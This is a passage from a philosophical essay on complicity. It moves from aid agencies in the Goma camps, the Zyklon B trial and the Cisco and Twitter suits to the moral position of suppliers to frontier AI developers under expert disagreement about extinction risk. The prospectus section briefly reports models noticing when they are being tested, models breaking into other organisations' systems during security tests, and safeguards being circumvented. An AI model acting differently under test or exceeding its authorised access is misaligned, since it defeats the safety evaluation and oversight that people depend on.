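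The equation agrees with the book's wording on the main points, which are that a person with no responsibility isn't to blame and that a contributor can be blameworthy without sharing the purpose at all. But the equation applies only to people who contribute something. Someone who merely cheers the wrongdoer on contributes nothing and, according to the book, isn't complicit, yet the second half of the equation still gives them a positive score.

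### An agency's score

Take an imaginary agency delivering food near Goma in November 1994. Suppose the leaders might keep control of the camp by stealing from this agency (probability 0.1), by stealing from other agencies (0.25) or by buying food in Zaire (0.15). There is a 50% chance that they lose control altogether. Only the first route needs this agency, so its centrality is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. To keep things simple, let that be the whole contribution factor. Give the wrong a badness of 0.9 out of 1. The agency knows what is happening and could leave, so its responsibility is 1, and it shares none of the militias' aims:

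$$CB = (1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2) + (1 \times 0) = 0.18$$

If better controls on distribution halved the aid agency's contribution, its score would fall to 0.09. If the agency had no way of knowing about the thefts, its score would be zero.

Now compare a sympathiser who gives the militia one sack of flour because he wants it to reconquer Rwanda. His contribution is only 0.01, but his shared purpose is 0.5:

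$$CB = (1 \times 0.9 \times 0.01) + (1 \times 0.5) = 0.509$$

He scores far worse than the agency, but this result depends on the scale used for shared purpose. If that scale runs only to 0.1, his 0.5 becomes 0.05, his total drops to 0.059, and the agency scores worse. The formula doesn't specify which scale to use. Reagle gives contribution a maximum of 1, but describes the top score for shared purpose only as a "max".

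The numbers are useful for tracking how a change, such as better controls or new information, affects one contributor when everything else stays the same. They are much less useful for ranking different kinds of contributors. The equation as written also adds shared purpose without multiplying it by the badness of the wrong, so sharing a shoplifter's aims counts as much as sharing a mass murderer's. That can't be right, and the equation is probably best read as a checklist with some structure.

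### Complicit and right

A score of 0.18 does not mean the agency should leave, because the score does not take the patients into account. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that the act can still be right. Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, begins with a case from Lepora's own work, which Slim (2014) recounts in a review. After a medical talk in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. It may well have spared someone an infection or a pregnancy, and it is hard to see what good refusing to answer would have done.

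Lepora and Goodin think medical and logistical help in the camps was justified at the height of the cholera epidemic. They leave open exactly when it stopped being justified, but the mortality figures show why it could. In a camp of 100,000 people, the rate in the Katale survey would mean 410 deaths a day, and the rate the Belgian section's doctor reported in November would mean 11. The figures come from different camps, and cholera epidemics also subside by themselves, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to medical care. The figures also don't show how many people would have died if everyone had left. But in July there were plainly many lives to save quickly, and by November the leaders had a firmer hold on the camps and each month of aid did less good.

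This way of deciding is broadly consequentialist, because it compares the results of the options. Lepora and Goodin defend it on the grounds that every option in the camps, including leaving, was wrong in some way. Some French staff would not have accepted the comparison. José Antonio Bastos of the Spanish section, in an interview with Binet, summed up their position as a duty to pull out regardless of the consequences. Fiona Terry, who ran the French programme in Tanzania, recalled long arguments in Kigali over whether leaving was about its impact or about MSF's own responsibility. Someone who thinks there are people one must never strengthen will find the formula irrelevant.

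Lepora and Goodin want an agency that stays to admit that it is contributing to a wrong and explain why, instead of pleading that its intentions are pure. Their theory also seems to give the agency a reason to make its contribution as small as possible, since the contribution still counts against staying. The Belgian section tried to do this by cutting staff and salaries. The theory also seems to require the agency to keep checking whether staying is still justified, since the balance of reasons can change.

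### Is complicity too cheap to admit?

If complicity can be right, an agency may find it easy to admit that it is complicit, say that the alternative is worse, and carry on as before. Someone who stays at an AI company to make it safer can do much the same. Slim expects some readers to find the approach too liberal for this reason, particularly those who want a flat refusal to deal with certain regimes or industries.

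Mellema holds that an accomplice's contribution is always morally blameworthy. This makes complicity a serious charge again, but it leaves the cholera doctor with two bad options. She can accept blame for saving lives in the only way open to her, or she can deny that she contributed to anything. Most people would choose denial. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity so that people notice their involvement early. Slim says the hope is that organisations will deliberate before a damaging course becomes hard to reverse.

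The camps suggest that admitting complicity early isn't enough. On 2 November 1994 a group of aid organisations, including the Belgian, Dutch and French sections of MSF, declared that their workers were becoming "unwilling accomplices" and threatened to withdraw. The Belgian and Dutch boards did not vote to leave until about nine months later. Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, the French section's legal adviser, told Binet that the Dutch report on the abuses began as an explanation of why MSF was leaving, then became something staff had to stay to keep updating. But Hanna Nolan, who worked on the report for the Dutch section, remembered it as a list of indicators for judging whether staying was still justified.

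Both may be right, because indicators don't set a threshold for leaving. In October MSF's operations directors had listed grounds for withdrawal, among them clear diversion of aid to the military and obvious military training in the camps. By mid-November MSF was publicly reporting visible military training around Bukavu, but only the French section left. It had announced a departure date and promised to reconsider only if there were major changes. The sections that stayed needed a reason to leave, and for months none of the bad news seemed bad enough. Admitting complicity commits an organisation to more when it also sets a date to stop work unless someone can make the case for continuing.

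## Zyklon B and Cisco: what a supplier must know or intend

A company that ships goods to a distant customer usually knows less about how they are used than an aid worker in Goma, who could often see where the food went. Lepora and Goodin's condition that the company "could and should have known" doesn't specify how much it has to find out. Courts have needed a more exact answer because they punish people. One of their most influential cases, the Zyklon B case, concerned a pest-control firm.

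### The trial of Bruno Tesch

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm Tesch and Stabenow for supplying poison gas to concentration camps. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, the firm sold Zyklon B, which was almost pure prussic acid, for killing lice and other vermin. Another company made the gas and delivered it directly to customers. Tesch and Stabenow also sent out technicians and taught soldiers and SS men to use it. This was a lawful business, but the SS also used the gas to murder prisoners, above all at Auschwitz. The prosecution said that deliveries there were nearly two tons a month in early 1944.

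The main witness against Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm, was a former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm. He said that in autumn 1942 he had found one of Tesch's travel reports in the files. It described a meeting at which army leaders complained that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed using prussic acid instead. Tesch recommended releasing the gas in a closed space, as was done to kill vermin, and undertook to train the SS. Sehm had written this down, but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered a travel report which stated that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Another said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that people were being gassed with it, and had seemed as shocked as she was.

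Tesch denied all of this. His lawyer argued that a man as careful as Tesch would hardly have dictated a state secret and filed it where any clerk could read it. He also argued that selling a product with lawful uses is not a war crime. The lawyer for Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's second-in-command, made the good point that killing even a million people took so little gas compared with killing insects that nobody would have noticed the difference in the sales figures.

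The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they must be sure that Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B, that the firm Tesch and Stabenow had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He thought the real strength of the case against Tesch was the general argument that a man of his kind must have known every little thing about his business. There was no direct evidence against Weinbacher, but he had run the firm whenever Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year, and he earned commission on its profits. The court convicted both men, and the British authorities executed them.

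The evidence against Weinbacher was weak for a capital case. If his lawyer was right about the quantities, the sales figures proved little, and the main remaining argument was that anyone in his job would have known. He was charged with supplying the gas "well knowing" its use, but in practice the court seems to have accepted something close to "should have known".

Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician, was acquitted. He had testified that he saw things in the camps that were contrary to human dignity, and that he had told Tesch so. The judge advocate asked whether Drosihn could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, since if he couldn't, knowing how it was used could not make him guilty. The report gives no reasons for the verdicts, but he was most likely acquitted on this ground. According to an exhibition panel from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017),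 an educational project about the Neuengamme camp, Drosihn had taught courses for the SS, which he denied in court. After the trial he returned to the firm as a partner.

### Owner, manager, technician

Weinbacher's lawyer argued that his client was only an employee, like the bookkeeper and the stenographer, whom nobody had charged even though they said they had known. But Weinbacher, unlike them, could refuse an order. The trial therefore implies that an owner, or a manager with authority over sales, has to stop selling to a customer after learning that the customer is using the product for murder. A technician or clerk without that authority is not guilty of supplying the product, even if they know how it is being used.

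Drosihn's acquittal protects technicians less than it seems to, because the charge covered only the supply of the gas. If he taught SS men to handle it while knowing what they would do with it, he made a contribution of his own that he could have withheld. The acquittal doesn't settle the moral question either. On Kutz's account, he had a participatory intention at least towards the firm's business, since he did his part in it for years.

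After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer also pleaded that the SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch. That may well have been true, but he was still executed.

### What counts as help

Aiding and abetting is the legal term for helping another person commit a crime or civil wrong. It has two elements, a contribution and a state of mind. International courts have developed both since 1946, and an American appeals court surveyed their work in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), a suit against the technology company. Judge Marsha Berzon, writing for the majority, concluded that the help must have a substantial effect on the crime.

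Harmless objects can have a substantial effect on a crime. A tribunal convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, of aiding atrocities in Sierra Leone. Besides weapons, he had given the rebels satellite phones and a guesthouse that they used for peace negotiations as well as for moving arms. The judges considered the actual effect of his help as a whole and did not require each item to have a substantial effect by itself. They also gave weight to an embargo that had made supplies hard to get elsewhere.

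In the case of Momčilo Perišić in February 2013, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal also required an accomplice's help to be "specifically" directed towards the crimes. That requirement would protect many people who supply an army that both fights battles and murders civilians. The same tribunal rejected it less than a year later. Without it, the argument that a product has lawful uses gives a supplier little protection, and courts must distinguish guilty suppliers from innocent ones mainly by the second element, the state of mind.

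### Knowledge or purpose

Most international tribunals have required knowledge. Berzon found that an accomplice need only be aware of a substantial likelihood that the help will assist a crime, and need not know exactly which crime. In the I.G. Farben case, another post-war tribunal applied a knowledge standard and acquitted defendants of war crimes over sales of poison gas to the SS, because the evidence did not show that they knew what the gas was for.

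Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, instead covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Two American appeals courts adopted this purpose standard for civil suits over violations of international law. Another had chosen a knowledge standard, and Berzon's court did the same.

Tesch's case shows how the choice between a knowledge test and a purpose test can change the verdict. If the second stenographer was right, Tesch was horrified to learn about the gassing but kept selling because it was profitable. He would then be guilty under a knowledge test, but not under a purpose test if "purpose" means wanting the killings to succeed, since he would have been just as happy for the SS to use all the gas on lice. If Sehm was right, Tesch had recommended a method and offered training, which makes it much easier to infer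 that he meant the killing to work.

"Purpose" might mean something weaker, though. Under Article 30 of the same treaty, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators, applies that definition to Article 25. On his reading even the horrified Tesch is guilty, and Berzon thought there would then be little or no difference between the two tests. They still differ for a supplier who thinks a crime is fairly likely but far from certain, because that supplier is aware of a substantial likelihood without being aware that the crime *will* occur.

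The best argument for requiring purpose came from Judge Robert Katzmann in 2007. American courts could enforce only international norms that nations accept universally, and every authority he found that recognised aiding and abetting would hold liable someone who helped on purpose. He concluded that purpose was the standard they all shared. Berzon replied that the treaty's wording was a political compromise, that under Article 10 it does not affect existing law, and that courts had applied the knowledge test in dozens of cases. She seems right about what the tribunals did. But Katzmann was looking for agreement among nations, and a treaty that 123 countries have joined is decent evidence that they did not fully agree on knowledge.

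The knowledge test is morally more attractive, for the reason Lepora and Goodin gave in the case of Sam's match. But the law has a reason for caution that private judgment lacks. Every bank and telephone company knows that some of its customers are criminals, and a crude knowledge test would make all these companies accomplices.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The suit before Berzon's court began in 2011. The plaintiffs were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party set out to suppress in 1999, or relatives of practitioners. They alleged that Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, had designed and helped to build much of the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that Chinese engineers could not then have built themselves.

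The plaintiffs' detailed allegations distinguish Cisco from a firm that only sold China routers. They say Cisco built a library of patterns in Falun Gong members' internet use so the system could identify individual believers. Cisco allegedly linked the library to databases that police across the country could consult, and trained officers from the agency responsible for the persecution. The plaintiffs say police then detained and tortured them or their relatives, beating them with steel rods and shocking them with electric batons. Some plaintiffs said interrogators had used information from the system to threaten their families.

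As evidence of Cisco's knowledge, the complaint cited brochures from Beijing trade shows that offered the company's services for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong. *Douzheng* is the Party's term for its violent campaigns. Shareholders had proposed resolutions about human rights abuses in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had reported on the torture every year since 1999. According to *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026), the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation which claimed that the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. The presentation is good evidence that Cisco marketed its products for use against Falun Gong, but weaker evidence that it knew about the torture.

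No court tried these allegations. A district judge dismissed the suit in 2014, partly because he thought the complaint didn't show that Cisco had substantially affected the abuses or known about them. The appeals court disagreed in 2023 and revived most of the case. Berzon thought the allegations would probably pass even a purpose test, because Cisco had allegedly won its contracts by tailoring its product to the persecution. Judge Morgan Christen praised her analysis of aiding and abetting but would still have dismissed the main claims, because they required an American court to rule on how China's government had treated Chinese citizens.

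Cisco's petition to the Supreme Court (Cisco, 2025) raised three questions, including whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose" is enough. The Court agreed to hear only the other two (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026).

The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both claims in June 2026, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for violations of international law. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding torture. Eight justices agreed that a second law, the Torture Victim Protection Act, covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture but not one who only helps. In July the Court formally returned the case to the appeals court, but the main claims are over.

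Cisco therefore escaped liability without a ruling on whether it was an accomplice. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that creating a right to sue is a matter for Congress and that judges risk interfering in foreign policy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids aiding torture. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech to Aid Repression Abroad*, objects that the decision ended any effective examination of the claims under federal law. Cisco's victory is no evidence that the allegations are false, and if they are true, the company was morally complicit on almost any of the theories discussed so far.

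### A service open to everyone

Three years earlier the same court had considered a company's complicity more directly. An ISIS member killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, and Alassaf's family sued Twitter and other social media companies, whose platforms ISIS used to spread its material. The family relied on an anti-terrorism law that covers anyone who aids and abets "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*. Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) notes that the justices were unanimous and defined aiding and abetting as conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing.

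American courts use six factors to decide whether help was knowing and substantial. The Federalist Society's summary of the case lists them as the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Almost none of these factors weighed against Twitter, which carried messages for an enormous number of users, including ISIS.

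The family had also argued that the platforms' algorithms recommended ISIS posts to users likely to be interested. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's answer that matching some content with some users did not turn "passive assistance into active abetting". The justices thought the real complaint was that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, and they wanted strong evidence of both help and guilty knowledge before holding anyone liable for that.

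A telephone company knows only in general that criminals use its lines, and it can say in its defense that it treats them like its other customers. A supplier that adapts its product to the wrongdoing loses that defense. The digital-rights group EFF drew this distinction in a brief supporting the Falun Gong plaintiffs, arguing that their case against Cisco was not about a company that merely provided routers or other general goods.

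Tesch's case suggests that a supplier can lose this defence without adapting its product. Zyklon B was a standard product, and the firm sold it to the army as well as the SS. Tesch was condemned because, if the witnesses were truthful, he knew what one customer was doing with it and kept accepting its orders. I am less sure this would be enough under *Taamneh*, since the platforms knew at least generally that ISIS was using them. One difference is that Tesch's firm dealt with the SS directly and repeatedly, while anyone could open a Twitter account.

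### When nobody has committed a crime

All these tests require a crime or civil wrong that someone could aid. Building a frontier model is not in itself an offence, and nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. So a chip maker is not aiding and abetting anything, even if it is certain that its customer is endangering humanity. If a legislature banned training runs that lacked a regulator's approval, a cloud provider that knowingly hosted an unapproved run could be an accomplice to the offence.

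A supplier can be morally complicit before there is any legislation, because exposing people to an unjustified risk can wrong them. The legal tests are still useful as analogies. A cloud provider that designs a data centre around one developer's next model is in some ways like Cisco, because it tailors its help. A company that sells the same developer ordinary payroll software is more like Twitter.

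Whether a supplier meets the knowledge test depends on what the wrong is. Suppose a supplier puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. If the wrong is the catastrophe itself, the supplier does not meet the test, because it is not aware of a substantial likelihood that the catastrophe will happen. If the wrong is exposing everyone to that 2% chance, the supplier does meet it, because it knows the developer is training and releasing models. The only remaining doubt is whether the risk is justified. At Tesch's trial nobody doubted that gassing prisoners was wrong, and the argument was about what he knew. With frontier AI, a supplier can know roughly what the developer is doing and sincerely think it acceptable. Whether such a supplier is reckless, or wilfully blind to the danger, depends on how it should treat disagreement among experts.

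Amazon, Google and Microsoft own parts of Anthropic and presumably want its models to succeed, but that doesn't mean they want anyone to be in danger. They therefore lack the required purpose under a strict test, but on Scheffer's reading they have it if they believe that the danger comes with the training in the ordinary course of events. His reading seems better for moral judgment. Courts have reason to be reluctant to ruin a trader who only wanted to be paid, but that reason doesn't apply to a customer or employee who is deciding whether to keep dealing with a supplier, since they aren't imposing a sentence.

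Within the supplying company, whoever decides which developers get scarce chips or computing power bears the most responsibility for the sale. An engineer who maintains the machines has no more say over that decision than Drosihn had over the deliveries to Auschwitz. But she does decide whether to do the maintenance, and she is responsible for that work if she knows the developer's conduct is wrong.

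## Anthropic's prospectus: knowledge when experts disagree

Bruno Tesch denied knowing what the SS did with his gas. Anthropic's suppliers, investors and large customers cannot easily claim similar ignorance of the dangers of AI, because the company described those dangers in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. But they can say that experts disagree about how serious the dangers are.

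### The warning and its conditions

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main warning in full. Anthropic writes that people inside the company, along with other researchers, regulators, policymakers and people in the industry, have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build, release and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The concern applies especially if people misuse, replicate or weaponise the systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy.

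In this sentence Anthropic reports other people's concerns without saying whether it shares them, and it gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger. The warning may also be exaggerated, since American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

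The rest of the risk section is more informative than the sentence alone, because Anthropic describes how far the conditions already hold. It concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company wrote, in a draft Reuters saw, that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic also admitted that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, and that four of its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, although it found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

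Someone who has read all this knows that well-informed people take the danger seriously and that the developer does not consider its protections complete. They still don't know how likely a catastrophe is. Lawyers would say that such a reader is on notice, meaning they know enough to have reason to find out more. A cloud provider negotiating a contract worth billions is certainly on notice, but someone saving through an index fund may not be, since they have probably never opened a prospectus.

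### How far apart the experts are

Two Anthropic employees had been much blunter in September 2026, after their colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure between 10% and 25%.

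Estimates elsewhere range from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). They differ partly because people are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) attributes one of the highest recent figures, 70% within three years, to Marcus Williams of OpenAI, but that figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

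Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers think. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026), so a minority must have given very high numbers. Those answers predate most of what AI systems can now do. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This doesn't show how high they think the risk is, because someone who puts it at 1% could support the same policy as someone who puts it at 50%.

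Professional forecasters tend to be less worried. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that specialists in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly converged.

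*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much the same human writing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest sceptical case, arguing in a 2024 essay that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Nobody has a record of comparable AI catastrophes or a theory for calculating their probability, so in their view the estimates are only feelings expressed as numbers. A forecaster's good track record doesn't help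 much, because it would almost never reveal that they put rare disasters at 1% when the true figure is 0.01%. Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it.

Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general. He co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects forecasts from 339 experts on matters that anyone can later check, such as how much American electricity AI will use in 2030. He and Kapoor have also argued that AI will spread slowly through society, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt and stay in control. That seems less true inside AI companies. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety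 research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numerical estimates is stronger, but it applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If there is no basis for an estimate of 10%, there is none for 0.01% either, so a supplier cannot cite this criticism as evidence that the danger is negligible.

### What a contributor may not know

Contributors who say "we didn't know" could mean that they did not know whether a catastrophe would happen, whether their own contributions mattered, or whether the developer was acting wrongly.

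Not knowing whether the catastrophe will happen is a poor excuse if the wrong is imposing the risk, just as not knowing where the bullet is would be a poor excuse for playing Russian roulette on a friend.

The prospectus contains almost nothing about whether a particular contribution makes a difference. A company that makes cooling pumps may not know whether its pumps speed up the next model by a week or not at all. On Kutz's account, this doesn't matter for anyone who intends to do their part in building the model. For Lepora and Goodin, such doubt makes the contribution less central and therefore reduces the blame.

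Whether the developer is acting wrongly depends partly on the size of the risk and the benefits. It also depends on how much danger anyone may impose on people who have not agreed to it, which is a moral question on which AI researchers have no special authority. Two suppliers might both put the risk at 1% and still disagree. One agrees with Scott Aaronson that a risk below 2% is no reason to stop, and sees nothing wrong. The other agrees with Häggström that the public must consent, and thinks the developer is wronging everyone. More research on AI might not reduce their disagreement.

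### Recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind that fall short of full knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Both definitions also require conduct far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that situation.

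Disagreement among experts is a weak defence to recklessness. Suppose Häggström's taxi driver has heard that some engineers put the chance of a fatal fall at 1% while others think the jump is safe. If he is unsure who is right and jumps anyway, he knows he may be exposing his passengers to a serious danger to save five minutes. He escapes the charge only if he is confident that the jump is safe. The law sets no fixed percentage for a "substantial" risk, and a small chance of death can be enough when the reason for taking it is trivial.

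Expert disagreement is a much better defence to negligence. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants because the drugs carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what he did, even if other doctors would have acted differently, and the hospital won. By analogy, a chip maker that sides with LeCun would not be negligent merely because Hubinger disagrees.

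The analogy has limits. English judges later added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical scrutiny, so finding an expert who agrees with you isn't enough. Patients also stand to benefit from treatment and can usually refuse it, while people who never use AI are still exposed to its dangers. And many people with opinions about AI own shares in AI companies. That gives some extra weight to the warnings from Hubinger and Marks, which could hurt their employer, although critics often suspect that talk of extinction also advertises the product's power.

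Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true. The classic American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), about a man who drove a car from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The appeals court held that someone who avoids looking so that he can deny knowledge may count as knowing. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it.

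Most contributors to frontier AI are not wilfully blind about the chance of extinction, because they could not find it out even by reading every paper on the subject. But a supplier could find out some narrower facts, such as whether a developer completed its safety tests before releasing a model, or what happened when a model broke into someone else's systems. If a cloud provider suspected that a customer had skipped its tests, and told its staff not to request the results in case they had to act on them, it would be in much the same position as Jewell, who chose not to look in the compartment.

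### Culpable ignorance

*Culpable Ignorance* (1983), by the philosopher Holly Smith, examines ignorance that is a person's own fault. A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He didn't know the risk, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals, as he should have. Smith calls his failure to read them a "benighting act" because it caused his ignorance. He is clearly to blame for not reading them, but it is harder to say whether he is also to blame for blinding the baby, since by then he was doing his best with what he knew. If he isn't, he is no more blameworthy than an equally lazy colleague whose patients happened to be unharmed.

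Gideon Rosen drew a much more radical conclusion in papers published in 2003 and 2004. He argued that people who act wrongly out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. So we have to look for an earlier failure, such as not reading the journals. But the doctor may not have realised that he needed to read them, and then we have to look further back. According to Rosen, the search can end only when we find a moment when the person knowingly did something wrong. Such moments are hard to identify, so we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. He applied this to moral as well as factual ignorance. An ancient slaveholder who never had reason to question slavery did something terrible, but may not have been blameworthy for it.

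Many philosophers find this too lenient. People often fail to inquire because they are arrogant or don't much care about others, and it seems reasonable to blame them for that even if it never occurred to them that they should inquire. But even on Rosen's view, the prospectus makes some contributors easier to blame. Suppose a director of a chip company reads the warning, thinks the board ought to get independent advice, and drops the idea because the order is too large to lose. That is the kind of knowing failure Rosen requires for blame. A director who reads the warning and sincerely takes it for lawyers' boilerplate has not failed in that way. She is probably blameless if Rosen is right, but if his critics are right, whether she is to blame depends on why she found the boilerplate explanation so convincing.

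Disagreement among experts can keep someone ignorant. A person who wants to keep selling can always find a serious researcher who says the danger is remote, and stop reading there. Looking for the best arguments on both sides would be some evidence of good faith.

### When disagreement excuses

Suppose a cloud provider is deciding whether to host one developer's training programme. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the programme would save eight million lives through better medicine, that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and that the programme is justified if it saves more lives than it can be expected to cost. The highest acceptable risk is then:

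$$\frac{8 \times 10^{6}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 0.1\%$$

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Justified? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 800 million | No |
| 1% | 80 million | No |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Yes |

Expert disagreement over whether the risk is 10% or 1% excuses nobody, because the programme is unjustified at either figure. Disagreement over whether it is 1% or 0.01% can excuse, because only the lower figure falls below the threshold. If the risk is really 0.01%, the developer does no wrong and the provider needs no excuse. If it is really 1% but the provider has good reason to believe it is 0.01%, the provider contributes to a wrong but has an excuse.

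Assuming a larger benefit could raise the threshold to Aaronson's 2%, which would make a 1% risk acceptable. Counting the future generations who would never be born would lower it, and insisting on consent would make the calculation irrelevant.

A provider that has no idea whom to believe is in a worse position than one that sides with the sceptics. If it gives each of the three figures an equal chance of being right, the overall probability is their average, about 3.7%, which is far above the threshold. Suppose instead it is fairly sceptical and gives 0.01% an 80% chance of being right, 1% a 15% chance and 10% a 5% chance:

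$$0.80 \times 0.01\% + 0.15 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.66\%$$

This is still more than six times the acceptable risk, mostly because of the small chance that the 10% estimate is right. If 10% and 0.01% were the only possibilities, the provider would have to be more than 99% sure of the lower figure for the programme to be justified, and disagreement among experts doesn't justify that much confidence.

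Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation, and they have a point. If every published number gets some weight, anyone can raise the average by publishing a very high one. A provider may reasonably give no weight to an unsupported figure. But it then needs an argument for ignoring that figure and for believing that the risk is very low, and pointing out that opinions differ isn't enough.

The provider may also be unsure how much its own machines matter. Suppose they account for a hundredth of the programme's effects, good and bad. At a risk of 1%, the provider's share is 800,000 expected deaths against 80,000 lives saved, the same ten-to-one ratio as for the whole programme. A small contribution therefore reduces the provider's responsibility without making the programme any more justified.

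### Would this stop all innovation?

Almost every new technology has had critics who predicted disaster. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a few people warned that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If suppliers had to stop work whenever someone issued such a warning, hardly anyone could build anything new. Heeding a mistaken warning can also do harm. After a 1998 paper suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, many British parents refused the vaccine and measles returned.

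In both cases, though, people could investigate and answer the warning. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. Researchers compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link with autism. Nobody has a comparable answer to the warnings about advanced AI. Some of the people who build it also give these warnings, whereas the physicists who built the collider were confident it was safe.

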